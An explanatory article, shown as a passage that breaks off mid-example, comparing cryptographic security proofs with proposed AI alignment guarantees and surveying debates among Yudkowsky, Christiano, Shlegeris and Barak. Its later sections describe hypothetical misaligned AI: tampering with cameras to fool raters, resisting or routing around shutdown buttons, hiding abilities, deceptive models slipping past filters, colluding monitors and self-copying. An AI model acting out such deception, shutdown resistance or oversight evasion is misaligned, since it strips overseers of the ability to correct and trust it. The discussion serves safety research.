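# Cryptographic security against arbitrarily powerful adversaries as a model for AI alignment guarantees

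## What does security against an adversary of any power mean in cryptography?

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and authentic against an adversary, which may be a person or a machine. Modern cryptographers back many of their methods with a mathematical guarantee that specifies what the adversary can see and do, what counts as a break, and how unlikely a break is. AI safety researchers have asked whether a guarantee of the same form could assure that an AI system will not act against its makers, even if it becomes far more capable than they are.

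Cryptographic security can be information-theoretic or computational. Information-theoretic security holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Computational security holds only against adversaries with bounded computing power, and only if some mathematical problem is as hard as it appears to be. Cryptographers speak of "any adversary" in both settings, so the phrase can mean literally anyone or only anyone who runs an efficient algorithm. Both kinds of guarantee come with a threat model, an explicit list of what the adversary can see, do and compute.

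### Unlimited computing power

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon asked how well a cipher holds up when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower" to study intercepted messages. He treated a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, with a secret key that selects one of them. The enemy sees the ciphertext (the encrypted message) and knows the whole design of the cipher, including how likely each key is, but not which key was chosen. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", because designers should expect an enemy to discover their system eventually.

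Before intercepting anything, the enemy already has some idea of what the message might be, which Shannon expressed as a probability for each possible message. After seeing the ciphertext, the enemy recalculates. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the recalculated probabilities always equal the original ones, for every ciphertext and whatever the original probabilities were:

P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)

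By Bayes' theorem, this is the same as requiring that every message be equally likely to produce any given ciphertext. The definition concerns how much information the ciphertext contains about the message. It doesn't refer to computing power, because no amount of calculation can extract information that is absent.

The one-time pad meets this definition, as a five-letter message shows. Sender and receiver share a key of five letters, each drawn independently and at random. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each key letter to the matching message letter, and subtracts 26 from any sum over 25. Suppose the message is SOUTH and the key is QDXBM.

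| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | O (14) | U (20) | T (19) | H (7) |
| Key | Q (16) | D (3) | X (23) | B (1) | M (12) |
| Sum, less 26 where needed | 8 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Ciphertext | I | R | R | U | T |

The receiver subtracts the key and recovers SOUTH. An eavesdropper who holds IRRUT can try all 26⁵ = 11,881,376 possible keys. The key QDXBM gives SOUTH, but VDABM gives NORTH and PJLQC gives TIGER. Every string of five letters appears exactly once among the results, and every key was equally likely to be the real one. An eavesdropper who thought beforehand that SOUTH was twice as likely as NORTH still thinks so afterwards. A faster computer produces the same results sooner, but they still don't reveal anything about which message was sent.

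A Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, can be broken from a few intercepted letters. Shannon took a passage beginning "creases to" at random from a book and calculated how probable an enemy would consider each possible reading after each intercepted letter. The enemy learned nothing from the first letter. After three letters, four readings had a fairly high probability. After four, two readings remained, with probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.63, and after five only the correct one was left. Having many keys is not enough to prevent this. A cipher that replaces each letter using a scrambled alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but Shannon estimated that some 30 letters of English are enough to determine a unique solution.

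Shannon proved by counting that perfect secrecy needs a key as long as the message. Any one key must send different messages to different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Under perfect secrecy, some key must take any given message to each of those ciphertexts, since otherwise an enemy who saw a ciphertext the message could not produce could rule that message out. A single key takes the message to only one ciphertext, so the message needs a different key for every ciphertext. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. Five-letter messages need 26⁵ keys, or a key of five random letters. A one-gigabyte video needs a one-gigabyte key, which both parties must already share.

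They must also never use the same pad twice. If the sender encrypts two messages with the same pad, an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. These requirements limit the one-time pad to special uses. Shannon suggested correspondence between the highest levels of command, and cases where there are very few possible messages, such as yes or no.

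"Unlimited" describes only the adversary's computing power. An enemy who steals the key can still read everything, and one who can alter the ciphertext in transit can do damage without learning anything. Suppose the enemy correctly guesses that the message is SOUTH. Changing IRRUT to DROUT makes the receiver decrypt NORTH, and working out that change requires only the difference between the two words. Perfect secrecy still holds, because the enemy gained no information from the ciphertext. The threat model covers eavesdropping but not tampering. Cryptographers have information-theoretic protection for other tasks, including proof systems that protect a weak checker from a prover with unlimited computing power, but each form of protection has its own assumptions about what the adversary may do.

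### Any efficient algorithm

Most encryption uses a short key for a long message, so by Shannon's theorem it cannot have perfect secrecy. To estimate how much ciphertext determines a unique solution, Shannon divided the size of the key by the redundancy of the language, which he put at 0.7 decimal digits per letter for English. A 128-bit key is about 38.5 decimal digits, so the threshold is around 55 letters. Beyond that, an adversary who tries every key will normally find only one that yields readable text.

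Computational security relies on the amount of work an attacker would need to do to read a message, such as trying every key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, turned the idea into a definition. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) started from a weakness in the public-key schemes of the day, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a matching secret can decrypt. Those schemes relied on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but such a function can still give away part of its input. One example is the remainder of gˣ on division by p, where p is a large prime and g is a suitable base. Nobody knows an efficient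 way to recover x in general, yet a quick test reveals whether x is odd or even. A leak of that size would ruin a game of cards over the telephone, which interested both of them, if it let a player work out the colour of a hidden card.

They required instead that whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, it can also efficiently compute without the ciphertext. They called this semantic security and described it as a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with limited resources. In their explanation, an adversary tries to guess a fact about a random message, first having seen nothing and then having seen the ciphertext, when it may even choose which fact to guess. If the scheme is semantically secure, seeing the ciphertext does not appreciably improve the adversary's success.

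Cryptographers now usually express the same requirement as a security game, played between a challenger who runs the scheme honestly and an adversary who tries to beat it:

1. The challenger generates the keys, and gives the adversary the public one if the scheme has one.
2. The adversary submits two messages of the same length.
3. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two messages accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
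4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

In this game, the adversary guesses which of two messages was encrypted. Its advantage is how far its chance of winning is from one half, the chance it would have by guessing at random. Against the one-time pad, every adversary's advantage is exactly zero. Goldwasser and Micali used a similar game and proved that any scheme that passes it is semantically secure. Public-key encryption must be randomized to pass, because if a message always produced the same ciphertext, the adversary could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matched.

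For a scheme with short keys, the advantage cannot be zero, since an adversary might guess the key. The definition therefore requires the advantage to be negligible in a security parameter k, a number such as key length that the designer increases to make attacks need more computation and be less likely to succeed. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k, such as k³. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it is less than 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k¹⁰⁰ is not. An efficient adversary can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, so if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the overall chance is also negligible, because a negligible probability multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

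A scheme is then secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. This includes adversaries that use algorithms nobody has thought of yet, so testing the scheme against known attacks cannot prove that it is secure.

### From a hard problem to a secure scheme

Goldwasser and Micali supported their claim with a hardness assumption, an unproved mathematical statement that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. Their problem uses a number n that is the product of two large secret primes, and the task is to decide whether a given number is the remainder of a perfect square on division by n. Anyone who knows the two primes can do this quickly. Without the primes, a standard quick test rules out some of the non-squares, but for the numbers that pass it, nobody knows an efficient method that does noticeably better than a coin flip.

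In the encryption scheme, the receiver publishes n together with one non-square y that passes the quick test. To send the bit 0, the sender picks a random number x and transmits the remainder when x² is divided by n. To send 1, the sender transmits the remainder when y times x² is divided by n. With n = 15 and y = 2, for example, 0 is sent as either 1 or 4, and 1 is sent as either 2 or 8. A receiver who knows that 15 = 3 × 5 divides the transmitted number by 3. The remainder is 1 for the squares, which encode 0, and 2 for the non-squares, which encode 1. Real versions use primes hundreds of digits long.

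The link between the problem and the scheme is a reduction, a proof that any successful attack on the scheme could be turned into a solution of the problem. Suppose an attacker can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, in the sense that it answers "yes" more often for one than for the other, by a gap of ε. Let each message be ℓ bits long. Goldwasser and Micali's argument then runs as follows:

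1. Walk from one message to the other, changing one bit at a time. There are at most ℓ changes and together they account for the whole gap, so at least one change accounts for ε/ℓ or more. Running the attacker on sample encryptions locates it. This yields two messages that differ in a single bit and that the attacker still tells apart.
2. Take a number whose status, square or non-square, is unknown.
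3. Build a ciphertext by encrypting honestly all the bits that the two messages share, and insert the unknown number at the one position where they differ. If the number is a square, the result is a valid encryption of the message with 0 in that position. If it is a non-square, the result encrypts the other message.
4. Run the attacker on this ciphertext. Its answer leans one way for one message and the other way for its neighbour, and so gives a guess about the unknown number.

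The guess is right with probability greater than 1/2 + ε/5ℓ. This edge is small, but multiplying the unknown number by a fresh random square changes the number without changing its status, so the procedure can be repeated many times and the majority answer taken. An efficient attack on the encryption would therefore give an efficient method for a problem that number theorists have failed to solve. If no such method exists, neither does the attack. Because the argument doesn't depend on how the attacker works, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented.

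*Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes a reduction as a simple "wrapper" around the attacker's program. The wrapper converts a program that breaks the scheme into one that breaks the underlying tool. Bellare also found the method's usual name, provable security, somewhat misleading. In his view, the central step is writing down the model and the definition, which proves nothing. The proof relates the security of the scheme to the security of something else.

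When a security proof assumes that some problem is hard, there should be good reason to trust that assumption. In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, the cryptographer Ivan Damgård asked that the underlying problem be as simple, natural and well studied as possible. Otherwise, a designer can end up with a statement hardly better than "the system is secure under the assumption that it is secure". Factoring a product of two primes easily meets his standard because the question is easy to understand and mathematicians had worked on it long before anyone built a cipher on it.

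Damgård also described a case in which the threat model is harder to get right than it seems. An adversary records all the encrypted traffic on a network in which every machine has its own key pair. It then breaks into one machine, reads its messages, chooses the next machine based on what they contain, and so on. The obvious proof that the adversary learns only the messages sent to the machines it has entered fails, because the standard definition of security covers a single key pair whose secret key never leaks. Damgård knew of a less efficient kind of encryption that does have a proof. He had neither a proof nor an attack for ordinary encryption, and he thought users could reasonably take the risk of relying on it if they knew they were taking it.

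### Faster machines and better algorithms

Raising the security parameter is a very good defence against faster computers. If hardware becomes a thousand times faster, ten more key bits restore the old margin, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Moving from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the adversary's search by 2¹²⁸ and adds little work for the user.

This arithmetic assumes that the adversary has no faster method than trying keys one after another. If a faster method exists, a longer key can sometimes make up for it. In 1996 Lov Grover discovered a search algorithm that finds one item among N in roughly √N steps. It runs on quantum computers, which use quantum mechanics to do certain calculations in far fewer steps. The algorithm reduces the search for a 128-bit key to about 2⁶⁴ steps, but a 256-bit key raises the number back to about 2¹²⁸.

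Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised the public-key scheme RSA in the 1970s. An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor n can decrypt. The running time of the best published factoring method for ordinary computers grows faster than any polynomial in the length of n, so users can stay ahead of it by choosing longer keys. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors in polynomial time, so longer keys would give much less protection against an adversary who could run it.

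Shor's algorithm factors a number n by finding the length of a cycle. For a chosen number a, the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by n eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle can usually be used to find the factors of n. For n = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the cycle has length four. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and 4 − 1 and 4 + 1 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the cycle length for a large n in reasonable time, but a quantum computer can find it quickly.

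With textbook arithmetic, the number of steps in Shor's algorithm and the work an honest RSA user does to decrypt a message both grow roughly as the cube of the length of n. Doubling the key length therefore multiplies the work of both attacker and user by about eight, so longer keys no longer give the user a growing advantage. Factoring keys of practical size needs a large, error-corrected quantum computer, but an adversary can store RSA ciphertexts today and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Storing one-time pad ciphertexts does not help the adversary, however long it waits.

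The same algorithm breaks Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, because the factors of n reveal which numbers are squares. Their theorem remains correct, but its assumption is false for an adversary with a large quantum computer, so the theorem gives no protection against one. Many cryptographers have therefore turned to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has published an efficient algorithm for these problems on any kind of computer.

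### Why the assumptions remain unproved

A proof that the problem behind a public-key scheme is hard would rule out surprises like Shor's algorithm, but nobody has one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Factoring belongs to NP, since anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. So does finding the secret key that matches a given public key. If P and NP were the same class, an adversary could find the secret key efficiently. Proving that any public-key scheme resists all efficient adversaries would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which mathematicians have tried and failed to do since the early 1970s.

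Even a proof that P and NP differ would not prove that ciphers based on hard problems are secure. It would show that some problems in NP have hard instances, but those instances might be rare, and a cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key a user might generate at random.

Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged the gap in 1984. They noted that complexity theory had not proved even a modest lower bound on the work needed to solve any natural problem among the hardest in NP, and the bounds available today are still far too weak for cryptography. They trusted the assumption because certain problems in number theory had resisted enormous effort for centuries. That is real evidence, and users rely heavily on it, but it covers only the methods people have tried and the kinds of machine they had in mind. Shor's algorithm, which solves some of these problems efficiently, runs on a different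 kind of machine, the quantum computer.

### What concrete security adds

A definition in terms of polynomials and "large enough" parameters does not determine which key length to use in practice. A scheme could satisfy the definition and still be easy to break at every key length below a million bits. Bellare complained that practitioners need to know how many steps of computation a scheme withstands at a given key size, and that the asymptotic theory captures this only loosely. He and Phillip Rogaway developed what they called concrete security, in which a theorem explicitly bounds the adversary's chance of success as a function of its running time and the amount of data it sees.

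His example is CBC MAC, a way of computing a short tag that shows a message has not changed in transit. It builds the tag from a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles blocks of l bits. Suppose an adversary sees q correctly tagged messages of up to n blocks each. Its chance of forging a tag for a new message is at most

ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2ˡ

where ε is the chance of telling the block cipher apart from a truly random function with comparable time and data. The formula turns into advice as soon as one puts in numbers. With 64-bit blocks, messages of 16 blocks and about a million (2²⁰) tagged messages, the second term is around 1 in 22,000. With 2²⁸ messages, some 270 million, it exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer promises anything. With 128-bit blocks and a million messages it is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴. Bellare set this beside a known attack by Preneel and van Oorschot, which breaks the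 tag once the number of messages reaches about 2 to the power of half the block length. Proof and attack nearly meet, so users know roughly where safety ends. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, did the same for two of the most popular ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, and matched their bounds with attacks there too.

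The same reasoning applies to reductions. Damgård considers a reduction that turns an attack taking time T into a solution of the hard problem taking time f(T). If the problem takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps to solve and f(T) is about T, an attack on the scheme also takes at least about 2⁸⁰ steps. If f(T) is T², the reduction guarantees only 2⁴⁰ steps, which a single processor doing a billion steps a second can complete in under twenty minutes. The scheme may be much stronger than that, but the proof doesn't show it.

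Goldwasser and Micali's reduction loses a good deal in this way. For a message of 1,000 bits and an attacker with a gap of 0.1, the guaranteed edge in deciding whether a number is a square is 0.1/5,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. A reliable majority vote needs repetitions on the order of the inverse square of that edge, which is a few billion. An attack that takes one second would therefore yield a solution that takes most of a century, which might not contradict anything mathematicians believe about the problem at that key size. Damgård still thought loose reductions worth having because they show that no efficient attack can bypass the hard problem altogether, and in his experience design errors usually allow such a bypass.

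### Alignment, capability and alignment guarantees

Applying this idea of security to AI requires defining alignment and capability. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend and does not deceive or work against them. Its capability is how well it can achieve outcomes across tasks, whatever its goals. A system can become more capable by running on more hardware, just as faster hardware speeds up a key search, or by finding methods its makers did not know about, much as Shor's algorithm introduced a new kind of attack on RSA.

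An alignment guarantee is a claim that a system will not behave in a specified harmful way, stated with its assumptions and failure probability. For example, a guarantee could state that the probability of a system with access to a listed set of tools sending a copy of itself to an outside computer is below one in a million per year, provided that a particular statement about its training is true. Nobody currently knows how to support that claim. "The system behaved well in testing" is not an alignment guarantee, because it specifies no harm, assumption or probability.

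## Why would anyone ask the same of AI alignment?

A developer might argue that an AI system is safe because it cannot find a way out of the computer it runs on. Like the security of RSA, that argument holds only until the adversary gains a method the designer did not plan for. Several AI safety researchers have therefore looked for a kind of safety that doesn't depend on any limit to a system's capability, though others think this is the wrong requirement.

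The search for such guarantees borrows an attitude from computer security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. They also repair faults that look harmless. For years, companies sent automatic emails from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com. Then someone registered that domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements. The companies could have recognized that the address was a mistake without foreseeing that bank statements would leak.

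### A system that could do anything

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed considering what an AI system would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would do harm, its designers have written a program that is safe only because it lacks knowledge and power, and Yudkowsky thought they should write a different one. A system can pass the test by failing safely, for example by suspending itself until its operators have looked at what changed, even if it couldn't use unlimited power well.

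Yudkowsky argued for such an extreme test because designers cannot be confident about the limits of an advanced system's power or how fast it might gain more, and because a failure in a far-fetched case usually exposes a general fault. If NASA engineers found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, they would conclude that the program had a serious bug, even if the planets would not line up for another century.

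The test changes what counts as an acceptable design. If programmers plan to watch a system for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button when they see one, they are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. Yudkowsky preferred a system that detects its own unapproved gains and pauses until someone has vetted them. He also preferred a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because if a system suddenly discovers thousands of new options, none of them will be on the permitted list.

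The test belongs to a broader rule set out in *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment. The rule is that designers should never build a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and then try to make the search fail. For example, if designers cut a computer off from the internet while the system is looking for a connection, they are relying on having thought of every route, including odd ones such as sending phone signals by varying the pattern of memory use. Yudkowsky wanted a system that would not go online even if it had a connection. Designers can still cut the connection as a fallback, much as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor even though they design the core not to melt.

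### How this differs from an unbreakable cipher

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test resembles Shannon's standard because neither relies on a limit to the other side's computing power, and both guard against methods that nobody has thought of yet. But Shannon's enemy doesn't know the key. An omniscient enemy would know it and could read SOUTH straight from IRRUT. Yudkowsky's test removes that last limit, so no cipher, wall or monitor could pass on its own, and passing depends entirely on what the system would choose to do.

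The one-time pad stays secure even if an enemy tries every key, whereas under the non-adversarial principle, an AI that searches for a way around its safeguards is already a design failure, even if it finds nothing. Shannon could prove his result by counting keys and messages. Yudkowsky offered no comparable proof about what a system will choose, and his test includes no failure probability, so passing it would be a design goal and not yet an alignment guarantee.

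Designers don't know how to meet the goal even in simple cases. A system with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task afterwards. Arbital describes what happens when designers try to patch this problem with extra instructions:

| Designers' instruction | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Value having a shutdown button | The system tries to stop anyone from pressing it |
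| Value a press whenever the operators want one | The system tries to stop the operators from wanting one |
| Shut down after a press | The system first builds another system to finish the task |
| Don't think about the button | The button keeps reappearing in any accurate model of the world |

In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, noted that many designs contain several subsystems, some of which may check others. He asked whether such a design must stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the rest do not. He thought that would be a nice property but an ambitious one, and he didn't expect large gaps in power to open up without the AI systems noticing. The reply was that the designers should build the system to detect such a gap, and then to limit the stronger part or shut down. Christiano was claiming that the dangerous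 case is unlikely, which is the kind of premise the test is meant to exclude. The premise may still be true, and a design that uses it could be much easier to build.

### A training method with no failure story

In 2021, Christiano described his search for a training algorithm that would prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out. It also had to be competitive, because developers would be tempted to abandon a safe method that produced much weaker systems.

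His method alternates between proposal and counterexample. He thinks of an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system. If he can tell one, he changes the algorithm or replaces it. He illustrated the process with three proposals:

1. **People rate predicted results.** A system learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action, and people rate the predicted videos. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It picks a plan that tampers with the cameras, because a convincing fiction scores higher than any real outcome.
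2. **AI assistants help the raters.** The assistants point out consequences that people missed. In the failure story, the system's picture of the world came from a vast search that nobody can divide into pieces for the assistants to check. It can predict events out of the cameras' view, but nobody can get those predictions out of it, so the tampering still goes unseen.
3. **Training considers only explanations that people can understand.** The chosen explanation must also predict the data. In the failure story, the system models the world as atoms and reads the camera data directly from them. Explaining how the atoms make up people and objects would add length without improving the predictions, so training leaves that part out.

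Christiano noticed that the third story is inconsistent if the simulation is complete, since a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But the problem returned when he imagined a coarser model that was still unfamiliar to people, so he rejected the simple version of the proposal.

He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He thought a failed search would also be useful, because it would probably turn up simple situations in which misalignment looks unavoidable. Working on paper let him reject bad ideas quickly, without waiting for experiments on systems that don't exist yet.

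Some readers doubted that such a strategy exists. Christiano had called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that developers should be able to avoid. One critic replied that it is the normal result of optimizing hard for almost any goal. Christiano compared it to insecure software, which is common but still results from avoidable mistakes. Another reader pointed out that most possible bridges would fall down, yet real bridges rarely do. The reply was that engineers can sketch a bridge that stands, but nobody can yet sketch a highly capable AI system that is safe. This is a serious objection to the 25–50% estimate, which Christiano based largely on intuition and on how often theoretical problems turn out to be either solvable or provably hard.

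Others objected that real neural networks will never learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. Christiano expected powerful systems to do some things that resemble tidy reasoning, such as logical deduction. He doubted that a method would work on complicated thinking if it failed on simple thinking.

Even a successful search would not produce a security proof. Christiano expected, at best, convincing arguments and several years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story. Goldwasser and Micali's reduction also covers unknown attacks, but a failure story can't rule anything out until someone thinks of it. Christiano compared his method to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, before they had definitions such as semantic security. One commenter thought cryptography's history was a reason for more pessimism.

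### When to assume the worst

People who make worst-case assumptions about AI often do so for different reasons. Buck Shlegeris separated several of these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), partly because he had caught himself confusing two of them.

One reason is that a misaligned system works against the people checking it. Suppose such a system proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. The system will probably find a harmful action that they miss, even if such actions are rare, because it is looking for them. If one action in a million would get past the reviewers and do serious harm, a capable system with that aim will try to propose it.

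Cryptographers also assume the worst to get a general solution. They suppose that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper. A method that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions. Shlegeris gave an example from alignment research, where people designing one kind of training assume they have no tools for inspecting a model's internals. They expect to have some, but they want a method that works without them. Christiano has a similar purpose in searching for an algorithm that works however the facts turn out.

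Neither reason applies to a training process that produces bad models only by chance. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on the training task. Gradient descent doesn't select models for being harmful. If half of the models it might find were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. A rare model that could go undetected in training and then cause a disaster matters only in proportion to how likely training is to produce it.

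The one-time pad has a similar feature. The key AAAAA adds zero to every letter, so it encrypts SOUTH as SOUTH. The sender doesn't need to worry about this, because a random draw has only a 1 in 11,881,376 chance of picking that key and the enemy cannot tell when it has happened. If the enemy could choose the key, the pad would not protect the message.

The right answer to the objection that a worst-case assumption is far-fetched depends on the reason for making it. If a system is searching for harmful actions, their strangeness is little reassurance. If the worry is that training tends to produce bad models, the objection should be answered with evidence about how common those models are. A researcher who wants a general solution can agree that the case is unlikely and keep working on it. An alignment guarantee may need both an estimate of the probability that training produces a dangerous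 model and protection against whatever such a model would do.

### An adversary without a description

The essay *Extreme Security* criticizes a common pattern in debates about AI safety. Someone proposes a way to oversee an AI system, and a critic imagines a system with exactly the abilities and plans needed to defeat that oversight. If two AI systems are to debate each other, the critic supposes that they secretly cooperate. If developers test what a system can do, the critic supposes that it hides its abilities. The essay compares this to fighting an "Evil Supervillain" who designed the system to pass every check. It argues that anyone who firmly claims an oversight method will fail needs evidence that training would produce such a system.

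The complaint is about a missing threat model. Even Shannon's adversary had a stated limit, which was that it lacked the key. An adversary with no stated limits defeats every defence, so it cannot be used to compare defences. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by asking for a system that isn't an adversary. But someone who proposes to contain a hostile system needs to say what that system cannot do.

*Extreme Security* concedes that arguments about which systems training will produce are fragile, and not something to stake the world on. A commenter added that developers might get a deceptive system without anyone designing it, because they train many possible models and filter out the ones that fail their checks. The filter lets through both aligned models and misaligned ones that happen to fool every check, so the risk depends on which kind is more common.

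Suppose that, of a million candidate models, 10 are aligned and 990 are misaligned but able to pass the filter. The filter correctly rejects the other 999,000, but only 1% of the models that pass are aligned. If 990 were aligned and 10 were deceptive, 99% of the models that pass would be aligned. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions, but the example shows that a strict filter can select for deceptive models even when nothing in the training process is hostile.

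### Could other systems keep a dangerous one in check?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who has also worked on cryptography, rejects the idea that each system must be safe at any capability. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people that pursues harmful goals, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has dozens of nuclear bombs. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated, and stronger states hold it in check.

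Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Attackers and defenders can both turn computing power into intelligence, so defenders can keep the advantage if they have sufficiently more computing power. The ratio they need might change, but he expects it to stay finite. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult. He concludes that no absolute level of intelligence makes a single misaligned system fatal.

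Barak acknowledges that his argument has a demanding condition. Aligned systems must dominate unaligned ones, and people need ways to ensure that the aligned systems pursue their assigned goals. The requirement therefore applies to most of the available computing power rather than to every system. If many systems share a training method that fails, they could all become misaligned, and the defenders would lose their advantage. A commenter on the copy of *Six thoughts on AI safety* on the discussion site LessWrong raised a version of this worry, noting that the most powerful systems could fill most computers with copies of themselves.

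Other commenters disputed the ratio. They argued that each dangerous technology is a separate threat and that defenders must stop all of them, perhaps within a few years. If defenders had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten independent threats, they would have only a 35% chance of stopping them all. Barak suggested that 5,000 biology experts on defence would have a good chance against 50 on attack. A critic replied that for some biological threats the attackers' advantage could be well over a hundredfold. Another pointed out that defence can require finite resources and still be out of reach, just as people in 1825 could not have deflected an asteroid, although the task is possible in principle.

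Barak conceded that he isn't a biology expert and that the argument is hard to settle with hypothetical cases. The critics had no measured ratio either, but their case is still stronger on this point because defenders can't tell from a finite ratio whether they have enough resources or time.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak gave another reason for defenders to keep a large lead in computing power. A much more intelligent player could predict an opponent's strategy and use moves that the opponent doesn't know exist. He noted that even such a player could not predict random choices. The one-time pad relies on this, but most of what a society must protect cannot be hidden with a random key.

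### Will failures appear early enough?

Yudkowsky restated his side of the argument with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barak responded in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where a commenter quoted a passage from the book's online resources. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must align a system before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the alignment must still hold once it is. They compare this to testing a colleague as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. He knows the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

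Barak replied that developers will see many generations of AI systems, each given longer tasks and more responsibility than the last. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in other work. He also doubted that one generation would stay quiet so that a later one could take over. He expected failures to grow visibly, although he accepted that people might explain them away.

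His critics answered that a capable system would have no reason to reveal itself before it could win. Developers could fix every failure they observed and still not know whether their monitoring works on a system that has a real chance of taking over. The argument for the omnipotence test is strongest here because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Even a gradual increase would bring systems into conditions that nobody had been able to test.

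In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, from March 2026, Barak wrote that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that alignment is not improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. He thought the most important good news was that models showed little scheming or collusion, so developers could use models to monitor other models. He warned that if models did scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

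*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (13 July 2026) calls the current situation "bounded misalignment", in which a model may misread an instruction or cheat on a task but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. Extra monitors are useful then. If each of three monitors independently misses a tenth of failures, together they miss one in a thousand, but adding monitors achieves nothing if they collude.

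Barak also considered AI systems that help to build their successors. He thinks misalignment will probably either grow or shrink through this process. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink as capability increases, but he doesn't claim to know that they will. He didn't precisely define bounded misalignment or guarantee that misalignment will stay bounded. He expects careful monitoring to show if it doesn't, but his critics think a sufficiently capable system could hide the change.

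## Can a weak judge get true answers from a far more powerful machine?

A monitor that cannot follow everything a system does has to rely partly on what the system tells it. Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied what a weak checker can learn from a powerful source that may be lying. Some of their results hold even if the source has unlimited computing power, which makes them the closest formal match to an alignment guarantee that would hold however capable a system became. But they concern only whether answers are true, and a system can give true answers while pursuing goals its developers never intended.

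### Questioning an all-powerful prover

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, which may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, which has only polynomial time and a source of random numbers. The prover claims that a statement is true, the verifier asks questions, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff defined these conversations in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar model at about the same time. An interactive proof must have two properties:

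- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with high probability, such as 2/3 or more.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with more than a small probability, such as 1/3, whatever strategy it uses.

The best-known example, by Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the relabelling. Showing that no relabelling works is harder, because a graph with 50 points has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them, and nobody knows a polynomial-time test that works for all graphs. The verifier can still check the claim as follows:

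1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
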